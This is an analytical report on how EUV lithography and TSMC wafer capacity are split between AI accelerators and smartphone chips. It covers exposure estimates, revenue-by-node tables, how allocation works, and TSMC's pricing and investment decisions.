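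Patel's figure may therefore be too high by a factor of two or more. The effect on the number of tools is smaller, because the memory stays the same. Halving the N3 wafers lowers the result from 3.4 to 2.5 tools per gigawatt.

### The ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

Fernandovd estimates that AI chips take only 0.43 tools per gigawatt, an eighth of Patel's figure. He was testing Elon Musk's plan for a factory complex called Terafab, which would make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI chips a year, and calculated that this would take about 700 million exposures and 430 tools. At that rate, 700 tools would make about 1,600 gigawatts a year.

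About half of this gap, in multiplicative terms, comes from the speed of the tools. Fernandovd assumes 220 wafers an hour at 85% uptime, which gives 1.64 million exposures a year, almost five times the real average in 2022. Patel's figure is much closer to what fabs have achieved. The other half comes from the number of exposures per gigawatt, which is 0.7 million for fernandovd and 2 million for Patel. Fernandovd's count of GPU wafers is easier to follow than Patel's, but it is for Blackwell, which uses an older process with about 15 EUV layers. He also adds only about 0.28 million exposures per gigawatt for memory, processors and networking combined, without deriving the number. In the reconstruction of Patel's total, DRAM alone needs three times that.

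A more realistic estimate for 2030 would assume that the average tool reaches 110 wafers an hour, as newer models join the fleet, and that each DRAM wafer needs 7 to 10 exposures. One gigawatt would then take 2.7 to 3.3 tools, and 700 tools would make enough chips for about 210 to 255 gigawatts a year. Patel's ceiling still roughly holds because he left out both the faster tools and the extra DRAM exposures, which largely cancel. If a gigawatt needs only half as many N3 wafers as he says, the range rises to between 260 and 330 gigawatts a year.

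The number of tools could be higher too. ASML had shipped 181 production tools by the end of 2022, and its later sales bring the total to more than 275 by the end of 2025, so fernandovd's figure of about 330 looks more accurate. The extra 55 tools would add 16 gigawatts a year at Patel's rate.

A fair range for Rubin systems in 2030 is 200 to 350 gigawatts a year, with Patel's figure at the cautious end. Later accelerators will do more computing per gigawatt and use different numbers of wafers. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that all EUV tools are interchangeable, but logic and memory makers own separate fleets. To reach 200 gigawatts with the wafer mix in Patel's calculation, about 42% of the tools would have to be in DRAM fabs. If memory makers had fewer, there would not be enough memory for the chips the logic tools could make.

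### How many phone chips an AI accelerator displaces

Chiam and colleagues expect phones to take 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and consider what would happen if some of those wafers went to AI. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders assuming that phone sales would grow by a few percent. But expensive memory was pushing up the price of phones, and by March there were signs that sales would fall by a little over 10% instead.

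The exchange rate also depends on how many phone chips fit on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², or about 717 times that of Apple's 98.6 mm² A19 Pro. Only about 650 whole chips fit, because rectangular chips leave unusable space at the edge of a round wafer.

Small chips also have better yields. If defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is its area and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 70% for an 800 mm² die means about 0.045 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, 96% of A19 Pros would work, or about 620 per wafer.

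The first two rows of the table are the scenarios from Chiam and colleagues. The last row multiplies the 25% scenario by four. The power figures use Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. The last column treats every phone processor as the size of an A19 Pro.

| Share of phone N3 wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Rubin GPUs | or Google TPU v7s | Power of Rubin systems | Phone processors lost |
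|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 GW | 14 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2 GW | 68 million |
| 100% | 437,000 | 2.8 million | 6 million | 8 GW | 270 million |

On these figures, each Rubin GPU with its supporting chips displaces nearly 100 phone processors, and a gigawatt of these GPUs displaces about 34 million. The first number depends heavily on SemiAnalysis's figure of 6.4 GPUs per wafer. If we count only the two GPU dies, a wafer yields 24 GPUs, and each displaces about 26 phone processors. That is more than the 16 expected from die area alone, because large dies waste more space at the wafer's edge and are more often defective.

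The 25% scenario frees more wafers than a normal fall in phone sales would. If phone companies needed 15% fewer wafers than they had ordered, AI companies would gain about 66,000 wafers, enough for 1.2 gigawatts. Patel expected the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026, and all 437,000 phone wafers would supply only 40% of that.

Those 8 gigawatts would also need memory and advanced packaging, which the scenarios leave out. By Patel's ratios, the memory would take about 1.35 million DRAM wafers. Reallocating the phone wafers would free 8.7 million EUV exposures, but the complete systems would need about 16 million.

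At Patel's rate, about 15 tools can make 8.7 million exposures in a year. Fabs will have an average of at least 308 tools during 2026, so phone processors on N3 take up about 5% of the world's EUV capacity. Phones use more than that in total, because their newest processors are on N2 and their memory needs EUV too.

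## Measuring how the capacity is divided now

No fab owner publishes how much of its EUV time each customer gets. The closest substitute is TSMC's quarterly accounts, which break down revenue by product type and, separately, by node. TSMC does not combine the two breakdowns, so readers can't tell from them how much of N3 goes to phones. To estimate the split, an analyst has to convert revenue into wafers and wafers into exposures, and use outside models where TSMC gives no figure.

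### Revenue by platform

TSMC calls its product types platforms. The largest is high-performance computing (HPC), which includes AI accelerators, and the second largest is smartphones. Fintool's *Taiwan Semiconductor* (2025), a transcript of TSMC's investor call, gives each platform's share of revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives the shares for the second quarter of 2026. The latest shares come from *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The dollar figures in the table are each share multiplied by TSMC's total revenue.

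| Quarter | Total revenue | HPC share | HPC revenue | Smartphone share | Smartphone revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 57% | $18.9 billion | 30% | $9.9 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66% | $26.5 billion | 22% | $8.8 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68% | $31.8 billion | 21% | $9.8 billion |

Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 30% to 21% in a year, but phone companies paid TSMC about as much as before. The $0.1 billion difference is within rounding error, because TSMC rounds its shares to whole percentages and each phone figure could be off by about $0.2 billion. Phones' share fell because TSMC's total revenue grew by 41%. HPC revenue grew by 68% and supplied $12.9 billion of the $13.6 billion increase.

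The comparison has to use the same quarter of each year because new iPhones go on sale in September, which raises TSMC's phone revenue in the third quarter. That revenue rose 19% from the previous quarter in 2025 and 10% in 2026, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Phone revenue fell 11% between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but part of that fall was seasonal.

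Phones may have used fewer wafers even though revenue stayed flat, because wafer prices may have risen. TweakTown's *TSMC's entire 3nm and 5nm production expected to be '100% booked' out* repeats supply-chain reports that TSMC would raise N3 and N5 prices by 5% to 10% in 2026. Phone companies are also moving to N2, where wafers cost more. If the average price of a phone wafer rose by 10%, the same revenue would come from 9% fewer wafers. Smartphone revenue also includes chips made on older nodes that don't use EUV, so phones' use of EUV could have changed while their revenue stayed flat.

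### How much of HPC is AI

HPC is a much wider category than AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* notes that it runs from entry-level PC processors and games console chips to server processors and AI accelerators. Kundojjala and colleagues point out that it also includes Apple's tablet and PC chips, and they estimate that Apple spent $4.9 billion on its M-series processors in 2025, half as much as on its phone processors.

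TSMC has occasionally given a narrower figure for AI, which according to TrendForce covers data-centre GPUs, other accelerators and the controller chips for HBM. TrendForce reported that these chips brought in a "mid-teens" percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected AI revenue to double in 2025. TSMC's total revenue was about $90 billion in 2024 and $122 billion in 2025, so Wei's forecast implies about $27 billion from AI accelerators in 2025, or 38% of HPC revenue. An analyst on the October 2025 call suggested that AI might be close to 30% of TSMC's total revenue, which would be about half of HPC, but TSMC did not confirm that number.

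AI has probably driven most of HPC's growth since then, but it is getting harder to separate AI chips from the rest of HPC. Wei said in July 2026 that AI agents were increasing demand for ordinary processors in AI data centres. Chiam and colleagues count these processors as AI, whereas Epoch AI counts only the accelerators. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* opens by giving SemiAnalysis's 86% forecast for N3 in 2027 as the share of "AI accelerators", although the original figure includes the supporting chips.

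TSMC also discloses how much its largest customers pay, without naming them. A Taiwan News story copied on SemiWiki reports that "client A" rose from 12% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 to 19% in 2025, or $23.2 billion. Client A is almost certainly Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia became TSMC's top customer. "Client B", presumably Apple, paid about NT$645 billion ($20.6 billion), or 17% of revenue.

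These disclosures allow a rare check on SemiAnalysis's estimates. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that Apple was TSMC's largest customer, with $24 billion, or 20%, of its 2025 revenue. That estimate was about a sixth too high, and Apple was actually the second-largest customer. An error of that size would not overturn the trend, but it is a good reason to treat the firm's estimates of customers' shares of single nodes as approximate.

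### From revenue to wafers

TSMC's revenue breakdown by node tracks EUV use more closely, because N2, N3 and N5 all depend on EUV. The 2025 shares in the table come from TSMC (2025) and the 2026 shares from 郑. They are shares of wafer revenue, which excludes packaging and some other services. Epoch AI's dollar figures for individual nodes imply that wafers bring in about 87% of TSMC's total revenue, and the table assumes the same percentage for 2026.

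| Node | Share, Q3 2025 | Revenue, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | None | None | 8% | $3.3 billion |
| N3 | 23% | $6.6 billion | 33% | $13.4 billion |
| N5 | 37% | $10.7 billion | 28% | $11.4 billion |
| N7 | 14% | $4.0 billion | 10% | $4.1 billion |

N3 revenue doubled in a year. N5 lost nine points of share while its revenue rose slightly, much as phones did.

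The simplest way to estimate the number of wafers from this revenue is to divide it by the price per wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses $20,000 for an N3 wafer, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000, and estimates 332,000 N3 wafers for the third quarter of 2025. SemiAnalysis's estimate for that quarter was about 300,000. Epoch AI suggests that its figure may be higher because it uses one fixed price, while real prices vary with the customer, the contract and the version of N3.

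This problem is larger in 2026. At $20,000 a wafer, third-quarter N3 revenue of $13.4 billion would mean 670,000 wafers, or 223,000 a month. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* cites supply-chain sources who put N3 output at about 150,000 wafers a month, rising to 180,000. Either TSMC makes more N3 wafers than these sources think, or it now charges $25,000 to $30,000 for each. N3 revenue doubled, but wafer output could therefore have grown by anywhere from about 35% to 100%.

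Epoch AI also estimates AI's share of wafers without relying on TSMC's platform figures. It starts from the number of accelerators that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold, shifts the sales dates back by about ten weeks to allow for manufacturing time, and adjusts for chips still in stock. It then divides by the number of working chips per wafer to get the number of wafers used. It estimates that accelerators took about 10% of TSMC's N3 and N5 capacity in 2025, up from 7% in 2024. On N3 alone, Apple probably used more wafers than the four AI designers combined. A second Epoch AI analysis, which assumes a longer manufacturing time, puts the 2025 share at about 12%.

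These percentages look low next to TSMC's statements. TSMC attributed a mid-teens percentage of its 2024 revenue to AI accelerators, or about $13.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that wafers and packaging for the four designers' accelerators cost only $7.1 billion that year, including $3.1 billion for wafers. If wafers accounted for the whole difference, AI companies would have spent about three times as much on them as Epoch AI estimates. Some of the gap must have other causes. TSMC makes accelerators for other designers too, its definition includes HBM controllers, and AI companies may pay more per wafer. Even so, AI's share of N3 and N5 in 2025 could well have been 20% or more.

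### N3 wafers that AI gained and phones gave up

Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI will take just under 60% of N3 in 2026 and 86% in 2027, an abrupt change from 2025. In January 2026, two months before that forecast, Kundojjala and colleagues wrote that Nvidia would overtake Apple on N3 by the fourth quarter of 2027. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If AI takes 86% of N3 over the whole of 2027, Apple can have at most 14%, and Nvidia would almost certainly have passed it well before the end of that year. Either SemiAnalysis raised its AI forecast a great deal between the two articles, or the crossover comes much earlier than its January wording suggests.

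TSMC's reported revenue lets us estimate how much of AI's gain came from other users. If AI's share of N3 revenue rose from 10% in the third quarter of 2025 to 60% a year later, its N3 revenue would have risen from $0.7 billion to $8.0 billion, while everyone else's fell from $6.0 billion to $5.4 billion. Other users' losses would account for only 8% of AI's gain. AI's share was probably above the yearly average by the third quarter of 2026, since Nvidia was increasing its Rubin production. If it was 70%, other users' losses would account for 22%. A higher starting share for AI in 2025 would lower both percentages.

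On this evidence, AI's growth on N3 so far has come mainly from additional N3 output and higher prices. Some of that additional output came from existing capacity on other nodes. Wei said in July that TSMC was converting N5 tools to N3 and sharing capacity flexibly among N7, N5 and N3.

Under the 2027 forecast, AI would displace much more of other users' production. If N3 output grows by 20%, in line with the increase from 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month, every 100 wafers in 2026 become 120 in 2027. AI would use 103 of those wafers, up from 60, and other users would get 17, down from 40. The 23 wafers that other users lose would supply more than half of AI's gain.

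Some of those 23 wafers will move to N2, and Chiam and colleagues think the N3 shortage is speeding up the move. If all of them moved, phones and PCs would still have 40 wafers and use about as much EUV time as before. AI would have 86% of N3 but only 72% of the 143 wafers across both nodes. In effect, AI's extra N3 wafers would come from the new tools TSMC installed for N2.

N2 should have room for such a move, since Wei expects its output to double in 2027, according to 郑. Apple is the largest N2 customer. Kundojjala and colleagues put its share of N2 and A16 combined at 48%. Phone chips will skip A16, which TSMC planned to start producing only in the second half of 2026, so Apple's share of N2 alone that year is probably above half. But AI companies should soon follow Apple onto N2. iClarified reports that more than a dozen companies, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon's chip design unit,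 should begin mass production on it in 2027.

### A rough division of TSMC's EUV nodes

The next table combines the reported revenue with the modelled shares. The user shares for N2 and N3 cover all of 2026, while the revenue is for the third quarter.

| Node | Wafer revenue share (reported) | AI | Phones | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 8% | Small (inferred from product launches) | Apple about half, including Macs (modelled) | No figure |
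| N3 | 33% | Just under 60% (modelled) | 20–24% (calculated) | 16–20% (calculated) |
| N5 | 28% | 15–50% (calculated) | No figure | No figure |

The N3 figure for phones is SemiAnalysis's 437,000 phone wafers divided by a yearly output of 1.8 to 2.2 million wafers, which is based on the monthly figures that Wccftech reports. Most of the rest goes to PC processors.

The N5 estimate is the weakest in the table. N5 includes TSMC's 4 nm processes, which are used for Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. The lower figure of 15% assumes that Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is right and that nearly all those accelerators used N5. The upper figure is three times as high, in line with the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and TSMC's statements. Both figures could be out of date, but Blackwell should still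 outsell Rubin in 2026, so AI accelerators still use this node. The table omits N7 because only some versions of it use EUV, and those use it for only a few layers.

Converting wafers to exposures requires a wafer price and a number of EUV layers for each node. The calculation below uses the top of Epoch AI's price ranges for N3 and N5, to allow for recent increases, and an assumed price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer.

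| Node | Wafer revenue, Q3 2026 | Price per wafer | Wafers | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | $3.3 billion | $30,000 | 108,000 | 21 | 2.3 million |
| N3 | $13.4 billion | $22,000 | 610,000 | 20 | 12.2 million |
| N5 | $11.4 billion | $19,000 | 600,000 | 14 | 8.4 million |
| All | $28.1 billion | | 1,318,000 | | 22.9 million |

N5 accounts for 41% of the revenue from these nodes and about 45% of the wafers, but only 37% of the exposures. A customer that moves from N5 to N3 and buys the same number of wafers uses over 40% more EUV time. AI companies are making this move, so their share of exposures is growing faster than their share of wafers.

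Based on the shares in the earlier table, AI takes 37% to 51% of the EUV exposures on these three nodes. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about N5. Phones take about 15% on N2 and N3, plus an unknown amount on N5. If N3 output were 540,000 wafers instead of 610,000, as the supply-chain reports suggest, AI's share would fall by only one or two percentage points.

These shares cover only TSMC's EUV use, not the world's. At its third-quarter rate, TSMC would make about 91 million exposures a year. Fabs have an average of 308 EUV tools during 2026, which could make about 182 million exposures a year at Patel's rate of 75 wafers an hour, so TSMC accounts for roughly half. Much of the other half belongs to memory makers. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's N5-class and newer logic chips at around 90%, so TSMC's shares are a good guide to advanced logic but not to EUV use as a whole.

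Samsung and Intel also use EUV to make logic chips, some of them for AI. Chiam and colleagues note that Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Neither company reports enough detail to divide its EUV use by customer. The AI chips that TSMC makes use between a fifth and a quarter of the world's EUV capacity, and the phone chips it makes on N2 and N3 use 7% to 8%.

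## How chipmakers decide who gets capacity

TSMC decides how to divide most of its capacity among customers years before their wafers enter a fab. By the time a shortage is obvious, TSMC can reallocate only a small part of its output. A customer's share therefore depends mostly on how early it committed and whether TSMC believed its forecast.

### From forecast to binding order

Allocation starts with a customer's product plan. Wei said on TSMC's July 2026 call that it takes more than five years to develop a new process and the products for it, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. During that time, customers design their chips around the rules of a particular node, so TSMC knows their plans several years ahead.

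TSMC then estimates demand in two ways, by adding up what its customers expect to need and by looking at the market as a whole. The sum of the forecasts tends to be too high. Wei said he believed each customer was telling the truth, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth", because chief executives have to be aggressive. For example, if three chip designers expect to supply the same data centre, TSMC will receive three forecasts for one building. A shortage makes this worse, because a company that expects to get only 80% of its order can ask for 125% of what it needs.

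TSMC therefore also talks to its customers' customers, most of which are cloud companies. In January, Wei said he had spent three or four months talking to both groups. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he had also looked into the supply of electricity, turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and the cloud companies had told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the October call, quotes Wei as saying that TSMC had begun sending its own teams to check construction and power at data centres in the United States. Wei wants the chips installed in working data centres, not stored, because a customer with a stockpile will order less later.

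According to Patel, customers commit to capacity by signing orders that they can't cancel or return, and some also pay deposits. All About Industries reports that customers have booked all the capacity of TSMC's new Arizona fabs until the end of 2027.

The terms may have become stricter in late 2026. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that TSMC now sets a credit limit for each customer, based on its balance sheet, past defaults and business outlook, and wants cash for any part of an order above the limit. TSMC reportedly also considers how far along the customer's data centres are. 东方财富网's *什么信号？台积电调整产能分配机制* (2026) attributes the story to the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times and adds that some customers have to prepay to secure capacity.

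Faisal (2026) reports in *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* that TSMC has not confirmed any of this. The data-centre checks match Wei's public statements, but the credit limits may rest on one newspaper's unnamed sources. If the limits are real, they favour rich companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Google over smaller designers of custom AI chips, several of which Faisal says are borrowing to finance themselves.

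### Moving capacity between nodes

A binding order does not produce new capacity quickly. Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the benefit coming in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC has to get more output from its existing fabs.

Chipmakers can get more output from existing production lines by running them harder. In a March article, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's N3 lines to exceed 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. They also reported that TSMC was moving some N3 process steps to other fabs. TSMC's quarterly output across all nodes, including those that don't use EUV, rose from 3.3 million wafers in early 2025 to about 4.3 million a year later, according to All About Industries.

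TSMC can also convert a fab from one node to another. It has been converting N5 equipment in Taiwan to N3, because the EUV tools already on N5 lines can also print N3 layers. N3 has more EUV layers than N5, so the EUV time for 100 N5 wafers is enough for only 70 N3 wafers.

TSMC can favour a group of customers without cancelling anyone's order by converting tools from one node to another. As Nvidia moves from Blackwell to Rubin, for example, TSMC can move tools from N5 to N3 at a similar pace. But a company that still sells an N5 chip can't use N3 wafers without redesigning the chip, and it may find N5 capacity harder to get.

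Wei said in October that TSMC was adding new N3 fabs because customers would need the node for years, although it normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target.

### What favours AI and what protects phones

AI companies have several advantages when chipmakers allocate capacity. Patel says TSMC earns higher margins on AI chips than on phone chips because its lead over competitors is larger there. Chiam and colleagues add that accelerators bring in more revenue because they have large dies and complex packaging, and that AI supplies most of TSMC's growth. The big AI labs have also committed to several years of computing power, which gives TSMC some confidence that chip orders will continue. The phone market is mature, so phone companies have little reason to order many more chips each year.

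Phone chips are protected mainly because TSMC can reassign their wafers only to an AI company that has a design for the same node. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all have designs for N3. But most AI designs for N2 were still more than a year away when Patel spoke in March 2026, so Nvidia could not simply have outbid Apple for that year's N2 wafers. This protection will weaken in 2027 as more AI chips reach N2.

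Phone companies also have long relationships with TSMC, and their demand has usually been steadier. If AI spending collapsed, TSMC would need them to fill its fabs, and it could not quickly win back a customer that had spent five years moving to a competitor. Wei contrasted this with buying milk at 7-Eleven, where a shopper who dislikes one brand can go to another store.

But phone demand does not currently look steady. Wei said in both July and October that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets and that TSMC was planning cautiously as a result. Expensive memory therefore reduces phone companies' sales and gives TSMC a reason to reserve less capacity for them.

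### The cases in Patel's account

Patel gives four examples of how TSMC decides who gets capacity. They are useful because TSMC rarely discusses individual customers, but independent evidence supports some better than others.

Patel says Nvidia got most of the AI capacity on N3 because it made firm commitments much earlier than Google or Amazon, whose chip programmes had also suffered delays. TSMC checked that Nvidia's suppliers of circuit boards and memory could keep up before giving it more wafers. Wei's description of checking racks, power and cooling supports the claim that TSMC looks at the whole supply chain. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. (CoWoS is TSMC's packaging technology for AI accelerators.) Nvidia also sells more accelerators than anyone else,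 so this evidence doesn't show that early commitment was the reason for its share.

Google's case shows that a customer who asks late may get little extra capacity. Patel says Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, and had to explain the sudden increase to TSMC. Much of the extra capacity was for Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Demand for Google's own AI products then rose sharply, and Google asked for still more. TSMC answered that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026, but could work with Google on capacity for 2027.

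Patel calls this story "the narrative I've spun myself" from supply-chain data, and the 5% to 10% figure has no second source. The story fits the planning times that Wei describes. However, Chen reports that Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna, received more N3 capacity in 2026 after increasing the number of AI chip designs it sent to TSMC for production. Customers can therefore get more capacity late, at least when another customer's orders change.

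The third example is Amazon, which has both Trainium and an ordinary server CPU, Graviton, on N3. Patel says TSMC is much keener to give capacity to Graviton than to Trainium because it considers CPUs a steadier business, and that it likewise favors AMD's CPUs over its GPUs. A cautious foundry would serve its steady customers first and give the remaining capacity to the fastest-growing market.

Wei confirmed in July that TSMC works with customers to balance their supply of processors, GPUs and other accelerators. He did not say that processors come first, and a simpler reason for the balance is that a GPU can't run without a processor beside it. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for processors will raise AMD's share of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2027. This supports Patel's view that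 processors are gaining, but the forecast is about demand, not TSMC's preferences. Amazon's extra N3 capacity came with new AI chips, which is slight evidence against a strict preference for processors.

Patel does not expect TSMC to push Apple off N2 to make room for AI, but predicts that TSMC might decide Apple needs slightly less than it orders and supply only that amount. According to Patel, Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needed and cut back during the year. If Apple needs 100 wafers, orders 110 and receives 100, it loses nothing in a normal year, but it can't make more phones if a new model sells unusually well.

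There is no public evidence that TSMC has done this to Apple, and in September Chen's sources still named Apple as one of TSMC's two dominant customers. But TSMC must be giving many customers less than they want. On the July call, an analyst suggested that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". If the analyst is right, the average customer would get only 67% to 77% of what it wanted, so Apple could take a small cut and still be treated better than average.

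Patel thinks TSMC could eventually ask Apple to reserve capacity two years ahead and prepay for equipment, as he says Nvidia, Amazon and Google already do. Apple could easily afford this, but it would lose the freedom to cut orders late in the year.

### Revenue per wafer and revenue per exposure

To get the most profit from a scarce machine, its owner would compare what each use earns per hour of machine time. For EUV, that means comparing revenue per exposure rather than per wafer. The table uses the same wafer prices and exposure counts as the breakdown of TSMC's EUV use, including the assumed N2 price.

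| Node | Price per wafer | EUV exposures per wafer | Revenue per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | $19,000 | 14 | $1,360 |
| N3 | $22,000 | 20 | $1,100 |
| N2 | $30,000 | 21 | $1,430 |

An N3 wafer brings in more revenue than an N5 wafer, but about 19% less per EUV exposure. If EUV time were the only scarce resource and TSMC could sell every wafer it made at both nodes, converting N5 tools to N3 would reduce its revenue. TSMC would have to charge about $27,000 for an N3 wafer to match N5's revenue per exposure.

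TSMC is converting N5 tools to N3 anyway. It may already charge that much, if the supply-chain reports on N3 output are right. Demand for N5 will also fall as customers move to newer nodes, and a converted tool earns more than an idle one. Chiam and colleagues say that a lack of clean room space also limits N3, so TSMC has to consider how much each wafer earns for the floor space it uses, as well as for its EUV time.

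Within a single node, AI and phone wafers need about the same number of exposures, so the more valuable wafer is also the better use of EUV time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, AI companies spent about $1.30 on packaging for every dollar they spent on wafers. At that ratio, an N3 wafer for AI would bring in about $50,000 with packaging, or $2,500 per exposure. If AI companies spent three times as much on wafers as Epoch estimates, which TSMC's figures allow, this would fall to about $1,570. An N3 wafer without packaging brings in about $1,100 per exposure. TSMC packages some phone processors too, so the gap between AI and phone wafers is smaller than these figures suggest, but AI wafers probably still bring in more per exposure.

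### Why TSMC does not charge more

AI companies would almost certainly pay more for wafers than they do now. Patel says a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 55,000 N3 wafers. At $22,000 each, those wafers cost $1.2 billion, while the whole data centre costs about $50 billion. Doubling the wafer price would raise the total cost by only 2.4%.

Phone companies could afford a smaller increase. A wafer yields about 620 working A19 Pros, so each costs around $35 before packaging and testing. Doubling the wafer price would add about $35 to the cost of a phone, which is modest for a $1,000 iPhone but a serious problem for makers of cheaper phones, who already face higher memory prices. If TSMC auctioned its wafers, they would probably drop out first.

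Wei has rejected this approach. He said in July that he could not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold because his customers would not survive, and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company whose margin was 86%.

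Restraint on pricing makes sense for TSMC, which expects to sell to the same customers for decades. A chip designer that feels exploited has a reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up, even if that takes years. But low prices also leave demand above supply and encourage customers to exaggerate their orders, so TSMC has to work harder to find out who really needs the chips.

TSMC plans to raise prices from the start of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports a base increase of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes, plus another 10% to 15% for customers that want more HPC capacity than they originally ordered. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) quotes a TSMC spokesperson calling the decision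 "not opportunistic".

If the reported surcharge is accurate, it would change how TSMC divides capacity. An N3 wafer that now costs $22,000 would cost a phone company up to $24,200 and an AI company that asked late up to $27,500. TSMC would then allocate its last wafers partly by willingness to pay, while phone companies and customers that committed early would pay less. AI companies could afford far more than the surcharge, so TSMC would still have to ration wafers.

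### Does TSMC build too little?

TSMC would not have to choose between customers so often if it had built more fabs. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that it has built too few because it bears the risk of overbuilding. Most of a foundry's costs are for buildings and equipment, which it must pay for whether or not orders arrive. If AI demand collapsed, TSMC could face large losses and years of low prices.

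Thompson's evidence is TSMC's capital spending. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and set off a surge of investment by cloud companies, but TSMC's spending fell in both 2023 and 2024. It rose by 37% in 2025, to $41 billion. Since new fabs take years to build, Thompson attributes today's shortage to the lower spending in 2023 and 2024.

Thompson thinks TSMC has passed the risk to the cloud companies, which lose revenue when they can't get enough chips. Building more would mean taking that risk back, and TSMC has little reason to do so while its customers have no practical alternative. In his view, only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest enough. But TSMC's customers are reluctant to use those companies, because moving a chip to an unfamiliar process takes years and might fail.

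A rough calculation supports part of this argument. At a 66% gross margin, a wafer that sells for $100 costs TSMC about $34 to make. Even if all of that cost were fixed, extra capacity would pay for itself on average if it had more than a 34% chance of being used. By that standard, a company whose demand far exceeds its supply should build much more.

The calculation leaves out the effect of spare capacity on prices. If TSMC built too much and its prices fell by 10%, it would lose about $18 billion a year in revenue at its 2026 level of sales, because the cut would apply to every wafer it sells. The calculation also assumes that new fabs are as profitable as existing ones, although TSMC says its overseas fabs and the start of N2 production are lowering its margin. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would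 be a "big disaster".

TSMC has since become bolder. In January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. It raised that range to $60 billion to $64 billion in July and kept it there in October. The midpoint is 51% more than it spent in 2025, and 70% to 80% of the money will go to advanced nodes. Wei said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, although there could be a dip along the way. He also said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

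TSMC's revenue is also growing fast, so this spending is less aggressive than it looks. The next table compares spending with revenue, using the midpoint of the 2026 spending range and the 44% revenue growth TSMC forecast in October. The 2024 spending figure is calculated from the 37% increase in 2025.

| Year | Revenue | Capital spending | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $90 billion | $30 billion | 33% |
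| 2025 | $122 billion | $41 billion | 34% |
| 2026 | $176 billion | $62 billion | 35% |

TSMC still invests about a third of its revenue, so it has barely increased the risk it takes relative to its size. Some of the extra money pays for more expensive tools rather than more tools, as Wei acknowledged in July. Analysts expect spending to rise again in 2027. The average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, according to 张, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS expected $90 billion.

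Thompson's explanation of the current shortage is therefore convincing, although it relies partly on hindsight. Phone and PC sales were weak in 2023, and few companies then foresaw how much AI demand would grow. His prediction that TSMC will stay too cautious is harder to judge, because most of the fabs it is paying for now will start producing in 2028 and 2029.

### Samsung's phones and Samsung's fabs

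Unlike TSMC, Samsung makes phones as well as chips, so it can choose between making its phones' processors itself and buying them. It designs its Exynos phone processors and makes them in its own fabs, but many of its phones use Qualcomm processors instead, including chips that TSMC makes on N3.

If Samsung's logic fabs were full, giving wafers to an AI customer could mean fewer processors for its own phones. Samsung would then have to weigh the profit from those wafers against the profit it could have earned on the finished phones, while TSMC only has to consider what Apple pays for a wafer. Samsung would therefore have more reason than TSMC to reserve capacity for phone chips.

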